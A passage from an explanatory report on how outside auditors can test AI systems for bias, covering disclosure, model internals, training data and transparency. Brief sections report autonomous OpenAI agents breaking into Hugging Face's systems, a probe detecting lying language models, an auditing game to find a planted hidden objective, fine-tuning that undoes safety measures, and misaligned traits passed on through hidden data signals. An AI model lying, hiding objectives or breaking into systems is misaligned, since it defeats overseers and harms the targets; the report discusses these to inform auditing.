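*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) also shows what an auditor can learn without that assumption. For one common pair of measures, classification errors and the parity gap, its method can sometimes identify an alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. This could matter in US discrimination cases, where the lawfulness of a practice can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative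 exists. But the paper is a preliminary draft, and applications to real data are still under development.

A more direct solution is to collect some of the missing outcomes. A lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and a hospital could follow up a random sample of unflagged patients. Courts have less freedom to experiment with detention.

### What medical providers disclose

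*TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing diagnostic AI, recommends checking whether false positive and false negative rates differ between demographic groups. It illustrates the basic rates with an example of 1,000 people, 200 of whom are "already confirmed cases" of a heart disorder. An auditor of a real tool would need to know how the cases were confirmed and whether the people counted as not having the disorder were checked as carefully. For the scan reader, the hospital should disclose at least the following.

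| What to disclose | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who labelled | Two radiologists, who did not see the tool's flags | Doctors who see a flag may defer to it, which makes the tool look more accurate |
| The rule | A biopsy, or a diagnosis within the following year | A label from the scan alone misses disease that doctors cannot see on it |
| Disagreement | How often the two radiologists differed in each group, and who decided | A single final label hides the cases that experts found doubtful |
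| Groups | How many patients in each group had a biopsy, a follow-up or neither | More thorough checks in one group will reveal more disease there |
| What is missing | Patients without a label, counted by group and by flag | Missing labels can hide missed disease |

Much of this is already standard in medical research. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, asks authors to describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it and to explain why they chose it. It also asks them to report how they handled missing data and whether the people who applied the standard knew the result of the test under study. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension, adds items on data handling and algorithmic fairness. But both are guidelines for research papers, so they do not apply to a company that never publishes a study.

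In the European Union, manufacturers must prove that a medical device is safe and effective before selling it. Van Kolfschooten (2023), in *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, found that the device regulation and the draft AI Act addressed technical sources of bias through rules on performance and data quality. They did not cover bias arising from how people use a device, such as when a doctor assumes that an older patient will not cope with the technology. The final AI Act requires technical documentation and appropriate accuracy for high-risk systems. Liu and colleagues warn that an accuracy assessment may be wrong if it uses only observed outcomes.

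Manufacturers also show regulators different information from what they publish. Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024), in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, searched for public information on 14 radiology AI products that had European approval in January 2023. They scored each product on 55 questions about its purpose, development, testing, ethics and limits. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Only three products had public information on how people had annotated the training data. Ten had published performance results, but only five had even partial results on fairness between patient groups. Published results for one of the five, the breast screening tool Vara, broke down performance by breast density and screening site but not by ethnicity.

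These scores are probably somewhat low. One researcher scored the companies, spending no more than ten minutes on each website, and the companies may have told regulators or customers more. The annotation question was about training data, so the study does not show how many companies explained their test labels. Still, an independent auditor relying on public documents could not have checked the reference standard for most of these products.

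### Political neutrality

Some questions put to language models have no reference standard comparable to a biopsy in medicine. Political neutrality is a prominent example, and it has commercial consequences now that US purchasing rules on "Unbiased AI" include it as a criterion.

In October 2025, OpenAI published a test that uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. A language model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. A month later, Anthropic published a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains the same task written from opposing political positions, and a language model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. The test also measures how often the answers acknowledge opposing views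 and how often the tested model refuses.

The two companies therefore use different reference standards. A chatbot that eagerly echoed every user, left or right, could do well on Anthropic's comparison of pairs, but the echoing would count as bias in OpenAI's test. Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. If the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual dispute, giving both sides equal weight is misleading, but people who disagree about politics often disagree about which disputes have such one-sided evidence.

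OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias, but that is a share of all answers, most of which have nothing to do with politics. On Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, its Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the grader, so although it did not give itself the highest score, every score depended on how it graded even-handedness.

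Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with other graders. An auditor could recruit people from across the political spectrum to grade the same answers, then publish each group's scores separately. If conservatives and progressives gave a model very different scores, averaging the scores would hide the disagreement the audit was supposed to investigate.

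## Access to the inside of the model

An auditor with outputs, group membership and a good reference standard can measure a gap between groups, but usually can't tell what in the model causes it. To help the auditor find the cause, a provider can release the probabilities behind each answer, the gradients (which show how sensitive the output is to each input) or the model's internal activity, or let the auditor retrain the model. There is fairly good evidence that access to probabilities and internal activity helps with bias audits, but little evidence that gradients or retraining do.

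### Probabilities behind an answer

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible token. Suppose a hiring model gives "yes" a probability of 70% for an applicant with a distinctively White name, and 60% for the same applicant with a distinctively Black name. If the system always prints the likelier answer, both get a "yes" and a paired test shows no difference. An auditor who can see the probabilities would find a gap of 10 percentage points, which could keep a weaker applicant from getting an interview.

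Some systems instead pick each token at random according to its probability. An auditor could then detect the shift from the answers alone, but the sample-size formula for selection rates suggests this would take about 350 queries for each version of the application. An auditor who can see the probabilities needs only two queries in total.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) studied 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers put tweets in African American English into sentences such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probabilities of adjectives that might come next. They did the same with tweets in Standard American English, some of which were translations of the first set. The prompts never mentioned race.

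When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant", but when the models were given only text in African American English, the strongest were all negative, such as "lazy". In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard American English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, the models favoured the death penalty in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases respectively.

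The study also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, associations with African Americans became more favourable, rising from 0.22 to 1.05, but associations with the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Auditors who asked only about race directly would have recorded a large improvement. For GPT-4, OpenAI's interface often did not return some of the probabilities, so the researchers had to modify their method for some experiments.

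Later models show a related pattern. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models with public weights the start of a real tweet in African American English and two possible continuations. All six gave the Standard American English continuation the higher probability. But when the researchers asked the models to choose, Gemma-3 picked the African American English continuation 63.4% of the time, so its preference for Standard American English was visible in its probabilities but not in its answers. That contrast may not be reliable, because in a later test on 2,000 other pairs, the same model picked the matching dialect only 42.9% of the time. The difference between the two results is far too large to be chance if both sets were random samples.

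Probabilities are also easy to misread. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) finds that the tokenisers of recent models tend to split African American English into more tokens than the same text in Standard American English. A longer string of tokens tends to have a lower total probability, whatever the model associates with the writer. Hofmann and colleagues largely avoid this problem because they compare the probability of the same adjective after each text. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of prejudice than comparing the probabilities of the two texts.

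### Gradients

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. Suppose a lender scores applicants as follows:

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.6 × years of career breaks

The gradient is 0.05 for income and −0.6 for career breaks. In a neural network, the gradients differ between applicants, so an auditor would average them over many applicants.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest using gradients to rank a model's inputs by influence. If sensitive attributes consistently rank high, the model may be discriminating. A low rank is much weaker evidence that the model is fair. The lender's formula doesn't include sex, so its gradient for sex is zero, but the penalty for career breaks could still lower women's scores. An auditor can find that penalty from the gradient but needs data on real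 applicants to see whom it affects.

Auditors can estimate gradients without access to the model's weights by changing one input at a time, but a scan of a million pixels would take about a million queries. With access to the weights, software can calculate all the gradients in one backward pass through the network. Casper and colleagues observe that many black-box attacks are indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. The faster calculation would also help an auditor search for two similar people whom a model treats very differently. The method suits scans better than CVs because it relies on slight changes to the input, which aren't possible with something like a name.

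### Finding and altering a direction for race

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first showed that ordinary tests can understate bias. They gave language models real CVs with names that signalled race and gender, told the models not to discriminate, and asked whether to interview each candidate. In a simple version of the task, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less in four models with public weights. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and culture description, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates.

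Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting Meta's language about diversity made little difference. An auditor who tested only one of these prompts could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about how the models behave under the other prompts.

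The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. The researchers examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning for 63 CVs on which its decision changed when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found no mention of race or gender.

They therefore looked inside the models whose weights were public. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An activation is like a point on a map with thousands of dimensions, and researchers have found that concepts often correspond to directions on that map. The method has four steps, which the researchers repeated at every layer:

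1. Run the model on invented scenarios about people of two races, and average the activations for each race.
2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number by its standard deviation, so that a few naturally large numbers do not dominate, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives the direction for race.
3. Work out how far each group's average lies along that direction, and take the midpoint.
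4. When the model reads a CV, move every activation along the direction to the midpoint, and leave the rest of it alone.

In symbols, if v is an activation, u the direction and b the midpoint, the altered activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

where v·u, the position of v along the direction, is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.

An invented example with only two numbers per activation shows the effect. Suppose the two groups' averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and every standard deviation is 1. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 6.4 and 1.4 along it, and the midpoint is 3.9. Now take two candidates with activations of (5, 5) and (2, 1), which differ only along this direction. Their positions are 7 and 2, so the method moves the first back by 3.1 and the second forward by 1.9:

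(5, 5) − 3.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.14, 2.52)

(2, 1) + 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.14, 2.52)

The layers that follow can no longer tell the two candidates apart.

Karvonen and Marks altered the directions for race and gender together. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test, and typically below 1 point. The loss in general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points and the smaller of two Gemma-3 models lost 3.7.

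The experiment helps an auditor more in diagnosing bias than in repairing it. If a gap nearly vanishes when the race and gender directions are neutralised, those directions probably helped to cause it. The researchers also replaced candidates' names with an affiliation to a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and altering the same directions greatly reduced the gap, even though the researchers had found those directions without using colleges. This suggests that the models treated the college as a sign of race.

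If altering a direction inside the model changes the racial gap in its outputs, that doesn't prove the direction represents only race. Scenarios that differ in race may also suggest differences in wealth or neighbourhood, and the direction could represent those too. An auditor can check by altering an unrelated direction by the same amount, which should leave the gap roughly unchanged. Directions also don't always work on new prompts. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved racial bias in two smaller models, but its results generalised poorly from one prompt template to another.

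The mere presence of information about a group is even weaker evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against tailoring than a set of harmless answers. If the classifier can predict it, the chatbot might still not use the information. The scan reader's internal activity could well reveal a patient's sex simply because male and female bodies look different on a scan. An auditor could find out whether that information affects the flags only by altering it and checking whether they change.

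### Permission to retrain

An auditor who can retrain a model can test whether it stays fair after fine-tuning. For example, an employer might fine-tune a general language model on its past hiring decisions, which could teach the model the employer's old preferences. Tlaie and Farrell recommend comparing fairness before and after such changes. The auditor should also retrain a second copy on neutral examples, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a new fairness gap came from the employer's data or from retraining itself.

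Casper and colleagues focus more on behavior that retraining can bring back, citing research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. If training against bias is as easy to undo, a model could pass an audit and become biased after a routine update. But that research concerned safety measures in general, so it is only indirect evidence about bias.

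Editing a model's activations can change its behaviour more than fine-tuning does. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* compared LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, with adding a direction for dialect to the activations in four layers. To choose the layers, the researchers scrambled the words that marked the dialect, restored one layer's activity at a time, and picked the layers that did most to bring back the preference for a continuation matching the dialect. Adding the direction raised the share of matching choices by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for LoRA. The models still chose the matching continuation only 50% to 66% of the time, so the direction explains only part of their behaviour.

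### When data can replace access

An auditor without access to the inside of the model may be able to compensate with more queries or a better method of analysis. Goyal and colleagues tested this most directly, using a simulated auditor called a probe, and found that hidden layers add little to an estimate of the parity gap. They trained the probe on 1,155 small classifiers whose gaps they knew, then tested it on 253 others. They compared five levels of access: the prediction alone, the logit, and three hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. They also varied the probe's size from about 500 to 200,000 parameters, as a measure of computing power.

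A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, generally more than extra access did. The result for computing power probably applies more to the probe than to real audits. The probe had to learn from examples how to estimate a gap, while a human auditor would subtract one average from the other, which takes almost no computing. Real auditors also don't have a thousand similar models with known gaps to learn from. The finding about queries is more useful, because any auditor's estimate improves with a larger sample.

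Data was a poorer substitute for deeper access to the model when the probe had to detect falsified answers. More queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the model's predictions, and only up to about 100 queries per model.

The third task was to detect when a large language model was lying. On the same scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the probe averaged 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 example replies, and 0.90 with no hidden layers and 3,000 replies. Deeper layers added almost nothing. The benefit of access also varied by model, with a gain of 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. A law that set the same access for every model could therefore require too much for one and too little for another.

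With full access and the most data, the lie detector scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds, and more access sometimes made it worse. A bias detector trained on names might fail in the same way on dialect or career breaks, so an auditor should test it on cues it was not trained on.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams with different access searched one language model for a hidden objective. As Goyal and colleagues summarise it, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team limited to an ordinary interface did not. This supports the view that outputs alone can be insufficient when auditors don't know what they are looking for. However, the evidence is limited to one model and a few teams. The successful team also had both the weights and the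 training data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

An auditor measuring selection rates for men and women already knows what to look for and can find it in the outputs. The experiment is more relevant to a bias that nobody has thought to test for, such as a penalty for belonging to a particular club, especially if a developer trained it in deliberately. Many biases probably have no such single source and may come from thousands of weak associations in the training text. A team that is good at finding one planted goal might not be good at finding those biases.

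### Whether internal findings can serve as evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who understands the mechanism can predict how the model will behave in untested cases, and that the developer can repair the part responsible. They also warn that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to reflect their actual reasoning, which is consistent with Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning not mentioning race or gender.

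The main counterargument is that internal findings are hard to interpret and standardise. Auditors with the same counts will calculate the same impact ratio, but auditors looking for a direction in the model's activations that represents race could choose different scenarios, layers and ways of altering it, and get different answers. Karvonen and Marks found in early tests that setting the race and gender components to zero worked in Gemma-2 and Mistral but damaged Gemma-3 so badly that it could not give valid answers. A fixed procedure could therefore work on one model and damage another. Tlaie and Farrell, who favour deeper access, acknowledge that there are no universally recognised standards for such assessments, and Casper and colleagues describe the thorough analysis of large models as an open challenge.

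These objections are strongest against an audit that reports only what a model seems to represent. They are weaker when the auditor alters something inside the model and reports how much the gap in interview rates changed, because a regulator can understand that result without understanding activations. Another auditor can also repeat the test if the report gives the scenarios, the layers and the size of the alteration.

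### Running tests without copying the weights

Providers worry that access to the weights would let someone steal the model. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto" white-box access, in which the weights stay on the provider's servers and auditors work through an interface. In one version, an auditor receives a mock model and mock data, uses them to write the tests, and then submits the code to run on the real ones. Karvonen and Marks's method would suit this arrangement. The code could find the race direction, alter it, and return only each group's interview rates before and after the change.

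The interface has to limit what the code can return. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to reveal much, but an auditor who receives both a neuron's activation and its product with a weight can calculate the weight by division. If the activation is 2 and the product is 0.6, the weight is 0.3, and enough such pairs could reveal the whole model. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for adjudicating a provider's objections to particular requests. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

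Auditors can instead work on the provider's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities, which shows that on-site inspection can work for sensitive technology. Tlaie and Farrell prefer this format, but in March 2025 they considered it unfeasible for AI. It has since happened on a small scale. In 2026, three researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI's offices after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could investigate only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Bias auditors who work on site would need to agree in advance which models they can run and what they can publish.

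Contracts and law can reduce the remaining risk that auditors leak what they learn. Financial auditors already sign confidentiality clauses, receive formal training and follow rules against conflicts of interest, and AI auditors could do the same. Casper and colleagues add that a provider's own employees may be more likely than auditors to leak information, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

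## Training data and development records

An auditor who inspects a hiring model may find that it gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, but not why it learned to do so. The model may have learned this from an employer's past decisions in the training data, or the developer may have chosen a poor target for it to predict or removed the wrong examples. Training data and development records can help distinguish these causes.

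### Five levels of data disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* divides disclosure of training data into five levels. At levels 1a and 1b the developer describes the data, and at levels 2a to 2c it gives some access to the data itself. The questions in the table apply the levels to the scan reader.

| Level | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, use of synthetic data, cleaning and filtering | Did the scans come from more than one hospital? |
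| 1b. Supply chain | Who collected, labelled and licensed the data, when and from whom | Who decided which scans showed disease? |
| 2a. Membership queries | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | Did the model train on scans in the auditor's test set? |
| 2b. Subset | Some of the records | Roughly what share of the scans are of women over 70? (if the subset is a random sample) |
| 2c. Full data | All the records used for one or more stages of training and testing | How many scans of women over 70 are labelled healthy? |

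An auditor can learn from a description of the training data what steps the developer took to improve the data, but needs to know the proportions to judge whether they are representative. For example, a developer could truthfully report that its medical scans came from three hospitals even if 98% of them came from one.

Membership queries don't reveal proportions either. Suppose an auditor asks about 200 scans of older women from a public archive and learns that 150 are in the training data. Those 150 could be 15% of a dataset of 1,000 scans or 0.015% of a dataset of a million. The paper therefore concludes that checking representativeness requires full access or a sufficiently large random sample.

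The sample can be fairly small. If 5% of 2,000 randomly chosen scans are of women over 70, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 1 percentage point

and it is about the same whether the full dataset has a hundred thousand scans or a hundred million. If women over 70 make up 15% of the hospital's patients, the auditor can be confident that the training data underrepresent them. But the sample has to be random. A developer that hands over a few hundred examples to illustrate the format has technically given subset access, and the auditor can infer nothing about proportions from them. The records also have to show each patient's age and sex. Text from the web rarely comes with any record of who wrote it, so even an auditor with all of it would have to infer the groups.

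Membership queries, which check whether a particular record was in the training data, are more useful for checking the audit itself. A model may have memorised the answers to test cases that it saw in training. If the test scans from group A were in the training data and those from group B were not, the model could score higher on group A in the audit than it would on new patients from that group.

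The five levels are not fully cumulative. The paper lists dataset information, membership queries and subsets as implied by full access, but not the supply chain. An auditor could read every record without learning who labelled it or whether the patient consented.

### What development records add

Full access to the training data also doesn't show what the developer removed. Suppose the scan reader's developer starts with 10,000 scans from each group and discards those below a certain resolution. Group B's hospitals have older machines, so the filter removes 4,000 of its scans and only 500 of group A's. An auditor with only the final dataset would see 9,500 scans from group A and 6,000 from group B, and might recommend collecting more from group B. An auditor who also had a record of the filter could recommend relaxing it instead, which would cost less.

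Records of the training objective can reveal just as much. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the racial gap in the health-care algorithm because they knew it predicted cost. Labelling instructions matter for a similar reason. If a developer asked people to rate CVs for "culture fit", an auditor would want to know how the developer told them to interpret the term. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access cannot establish whether developers follow best practices.

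Internal tests can show what a developer knew. Amazon's own testing found that its CV-screening tool systematically disadvantaged women. Reuters reported the case in 2018, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) uses it as an example of how secrecy can hide discrimination. An outsider with black-box access might well have found the same bias, but could not have learned when Amazon found it or what the company did next.

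Developers choose which internal tests to run and which to report, so auditors should not accept a good result without checking it. *Same Model, Different People* cites an analysis in which one model's fairness scores varied widely with choices about design and evaluation, so a developer could pick a flattering score. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) repeats a related warning about "D-hacking", that fairness improvements on the training data may not carry over to new people, so requiring developers to report them could invite manipulation.

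Selective reporting can hide a gap even if every test is conducted honestly. For example, a developer might test 20 versions of the scan reader, each on a new sample of 1,000 patients per group. If every version has a true gap in flag rates of 5 points, each measured gap has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the smallest of the 20 would average only about 1 point. An auditor who sees only that result would greatly underestimate the gap. The auditor therefore needs a list of all the tests or a fresh test of the chosen version.

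Datasheets and model cards summarise this information. A datasheet explains why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and which uses they recommend. It mostly contains information at levels 1a and 1b. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses and, ideally, its test results for different groups of people. Both are useful starting points, but the developer usually writes them and decides how much detail to include.

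### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 a year earlier. The fall may be partly due to a harder test, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged, and to fewer companies submitting reports. But some companies had also stopped disclosing information they used to disclose.

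Training data was among the weakest areas. Companies met 31% of the indicators on how they acquired data and 15% of those on what the data contained. The five indicators on contents cover the data's size, its mix of languages, its mix of subject areas, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could replicate it. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, met none of them. IBM met all five, and without it the average would have been about 8%. AI21 Labs met 92% of the indicators on acquisition and none on contents, so an auditor could learn much about where its data came from but almost nothing about what was in it.

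Even after a perfect score, a bias auditor would still need to examine how the data represent men and women or different racial groups, because none of the five indicators covers this. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, which shares two authors with the index, notes that the index does not make the purpose of each data indicator clear.

Wan and colleagues found that the model cards and technical reports many companies publish generally lack essential information about the model. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, met none of the indicators on basics such as the model's size and architecture. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published tests of risks at release, and outsiders could repeat only IBM's. No company disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data.

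These scores describe models that were current in May 2025, and companies may have changed their practices since. Developers that publish a model's weights often keep its training data secret. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open-model releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

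Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation, since IBM disclosed everything the index covers on this subject. Companies also argue that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that regulators can ordinarily require companies to disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices without causing either harm. They propose disclosure in stages, in which the provider would first publish its error rates and outcomes by group, since these reveal little to competitors or applicants. Large disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the provider could try to rebut.

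The proposal would spare many providers from opening their records, but the first stage works only with a good reference standard. For example, checking the health-care algorithm for errors in predicted cost would not have revealed its bias.

### What public registers show

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms that public bodies use. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) assessed two German platforms against a checklist drawn from a proposal for a national register. One, *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (MaKI), covers public administration and listed 115 active systems in May 2026. The other, *Plattform Lernende Systeme*, mainly promotes research and industry and listed 1,305 projects.

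Both platforms covered basics such as a system's purpose and the institution responsible reasonably well, but details such as training data and validation procedures were generally not public. MaKI has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. The other platform published nothing about risk assessments. Entries on both are voluntary.

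The checklist gives every item equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. The overall tallies therefore mean little, and the empty fields are better evidence. A citizen could use MaKI to find out that an agency has a system, but a bias auditor would have to ask the agency for nearly everything else.

Better forms would help only somewhat. The Dutch national standard has no separate field for training data. A standard from the Eurocities network has one, plus an optional field for biases in the data and how the developer compensates for them. However, its answers are free text and participation is voluntary. Neither standard has a field for attaching a datasheet or model card, which would easily give specialists more detail without burdening other readers.

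Peljto and colleagues also cite Nieuwenhuizen's research on Dutch registers, which found that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment and that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. But the research also found that filling in the form made civil servants think about whether a system was justified and how to manage its risks. Registers may therefore reduce bias a little even when outsiders learn almost nothing from them.

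### A study of open training data

A few developers release their training data, which lets researchers compare a model's behaviour with that data. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for political opinions in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They studied OLMo 3, which has public data from every main stage of training, and two older open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia.

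They proceeded in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of documents from each dataset, typically about 200,000, leaving out code, mathematics and text not in English. This is subset access, and the smallest of the samples still contained thousands of political documents.
2. Have two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.
3. Have another language model judge whether the political documents support or oppose eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules. The score for each policy is (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing), so 300 documents in favour and 100 against would give 0.5.
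4. Ask the trained models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides, 2,160 times each in varied wording, and compare their positions on the eight policies with those in the data.

| Training data | Model | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training | OLMo 3 base | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Later pre-training | OLMo 3 base | 1.66 | 0.91 |
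| Example conversations | OLMo 3, first fine-tuning | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preferred answers | OLMo 3, second fine-tuning | 4.46 | 0.93 |
| Pre-training | Falcon 2 | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pre-training | Pythia | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |

The average correlation between the model's positions and the data's was 0.88, which is strong. A correlation of 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. The fine-tuning data were the most lopsided, but OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before fine-tuning. An auditor who could only question the finished chatbot would not have known that and might have attributed the whole slant to fine-tuning.

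The ratios are less certain. On a test set of news articles, the classifier found 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, which suggests the true imbalance is larger. But most of those articles were political, while about 95% of the pre-training documents were not, so false positives could make up a larger share of the count. A separate check based on the known leanings of news outlets found an imbalance in the same direction.

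The correlations are also weaker evidence about causes than they look. Each rests on only eight policies, and the 95% interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the data would change the model. The pre-training datasets also closely resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their positions, so a model's opinions would probably match another model's data almost as well as its own. To settle the question, researchers would have to train the same model on versions of the data with different political balances.

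### Why the data cannot settle the matter

Developers can offset an imbalance in the data during training. If 800 scans come from group A and 200 from group B, a developer can count each of group B's scans four times, so that both groups have equal influence on the model. An auditor who saw only the dataset would find that group B supplied 20% of the scans and might wrongly expect it to have less influence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* notes that this reweighting can happen in the training algorithm, which no current transparency requirement covers. It concludes that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A model trained on representative data may still be biased if, for example, the labels are wrong more often for one group.

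Model multiplicity is a deeper problem, because it remains even if the auditor knows the data and the training method. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a formal definition. Two models exhibit multiplicity if

difference in performance ≤ ε, on every performance measure

difference in some other property > ε′

where ε and ε′ are tolerances that the auditor chooses. The other property might be individual predictions, explanations or fairness.

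Judged against the doctors' diagnoses, the scan reader misclassifies 360 of its 2,000 patients and detects 75% of the recorded disease in each group. A second model could make the same number of mistakes but miss 50 fewer sick patients in group A and 50 more in group B. Both models would be 82% accurate, but the second would detect 83% of the recorded disease in group A and only 65% in group B.

*Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites work by Ganesh and colleagues, who found that measures of group fairness varied substantially between training runs and traced the variation to randomness in training.

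Two models can also make the same predictions for different reasons. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes two credit-scoring models that made identical predictions on every case in a dataset, although gender influenced one and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. An auditor with only the dataset and those predictions could not have told the models apart.

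*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that multiplicity, the existence of many models with about equal accuracy, also lets a developer look for a fairer model with little loss of accuracy. Only development records can show whether the developer looked, provided they list the models it rejected.

Data can even pass on traits that nobody can see in them. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. An auditor with full access to the data would have found only numbers. The version published in Nature in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that the traits were passed on even after filtering, and that broadly misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way.

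It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on models with public weights. LoRA keeps a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 13% when it had none, compared with 9% before training.

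Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact. That conclusion is convincing for the models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training methods OpenAI does not disclose. Both teams mostly studied simple preferences, such as favourite animals, so their experiments provide only indirect evidence about racial or gender bias.

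If a developer trained a model on synthetic data, an auditor should ask which model generated the data and test that model for the same biases. Seven of the 13 companies in Wan and colleagues' index disclosed which other models theirs were derived from. The auditor should also test the finished system with the system prompt that its users get, because a trait that depends on the prompt could disappear without it.

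## Audits with near-complete disclosure

Outside auditors rarely get access to a model, its training data and its development records together. Journalists at one newsroom obtained nearly all of this for two Dutch welfare systems, in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. The same newsroom also investigated a Swedish system using its results and a French one using its code. All four systems select people for benefits investigations, so a group with a higher selection rate is worse off.

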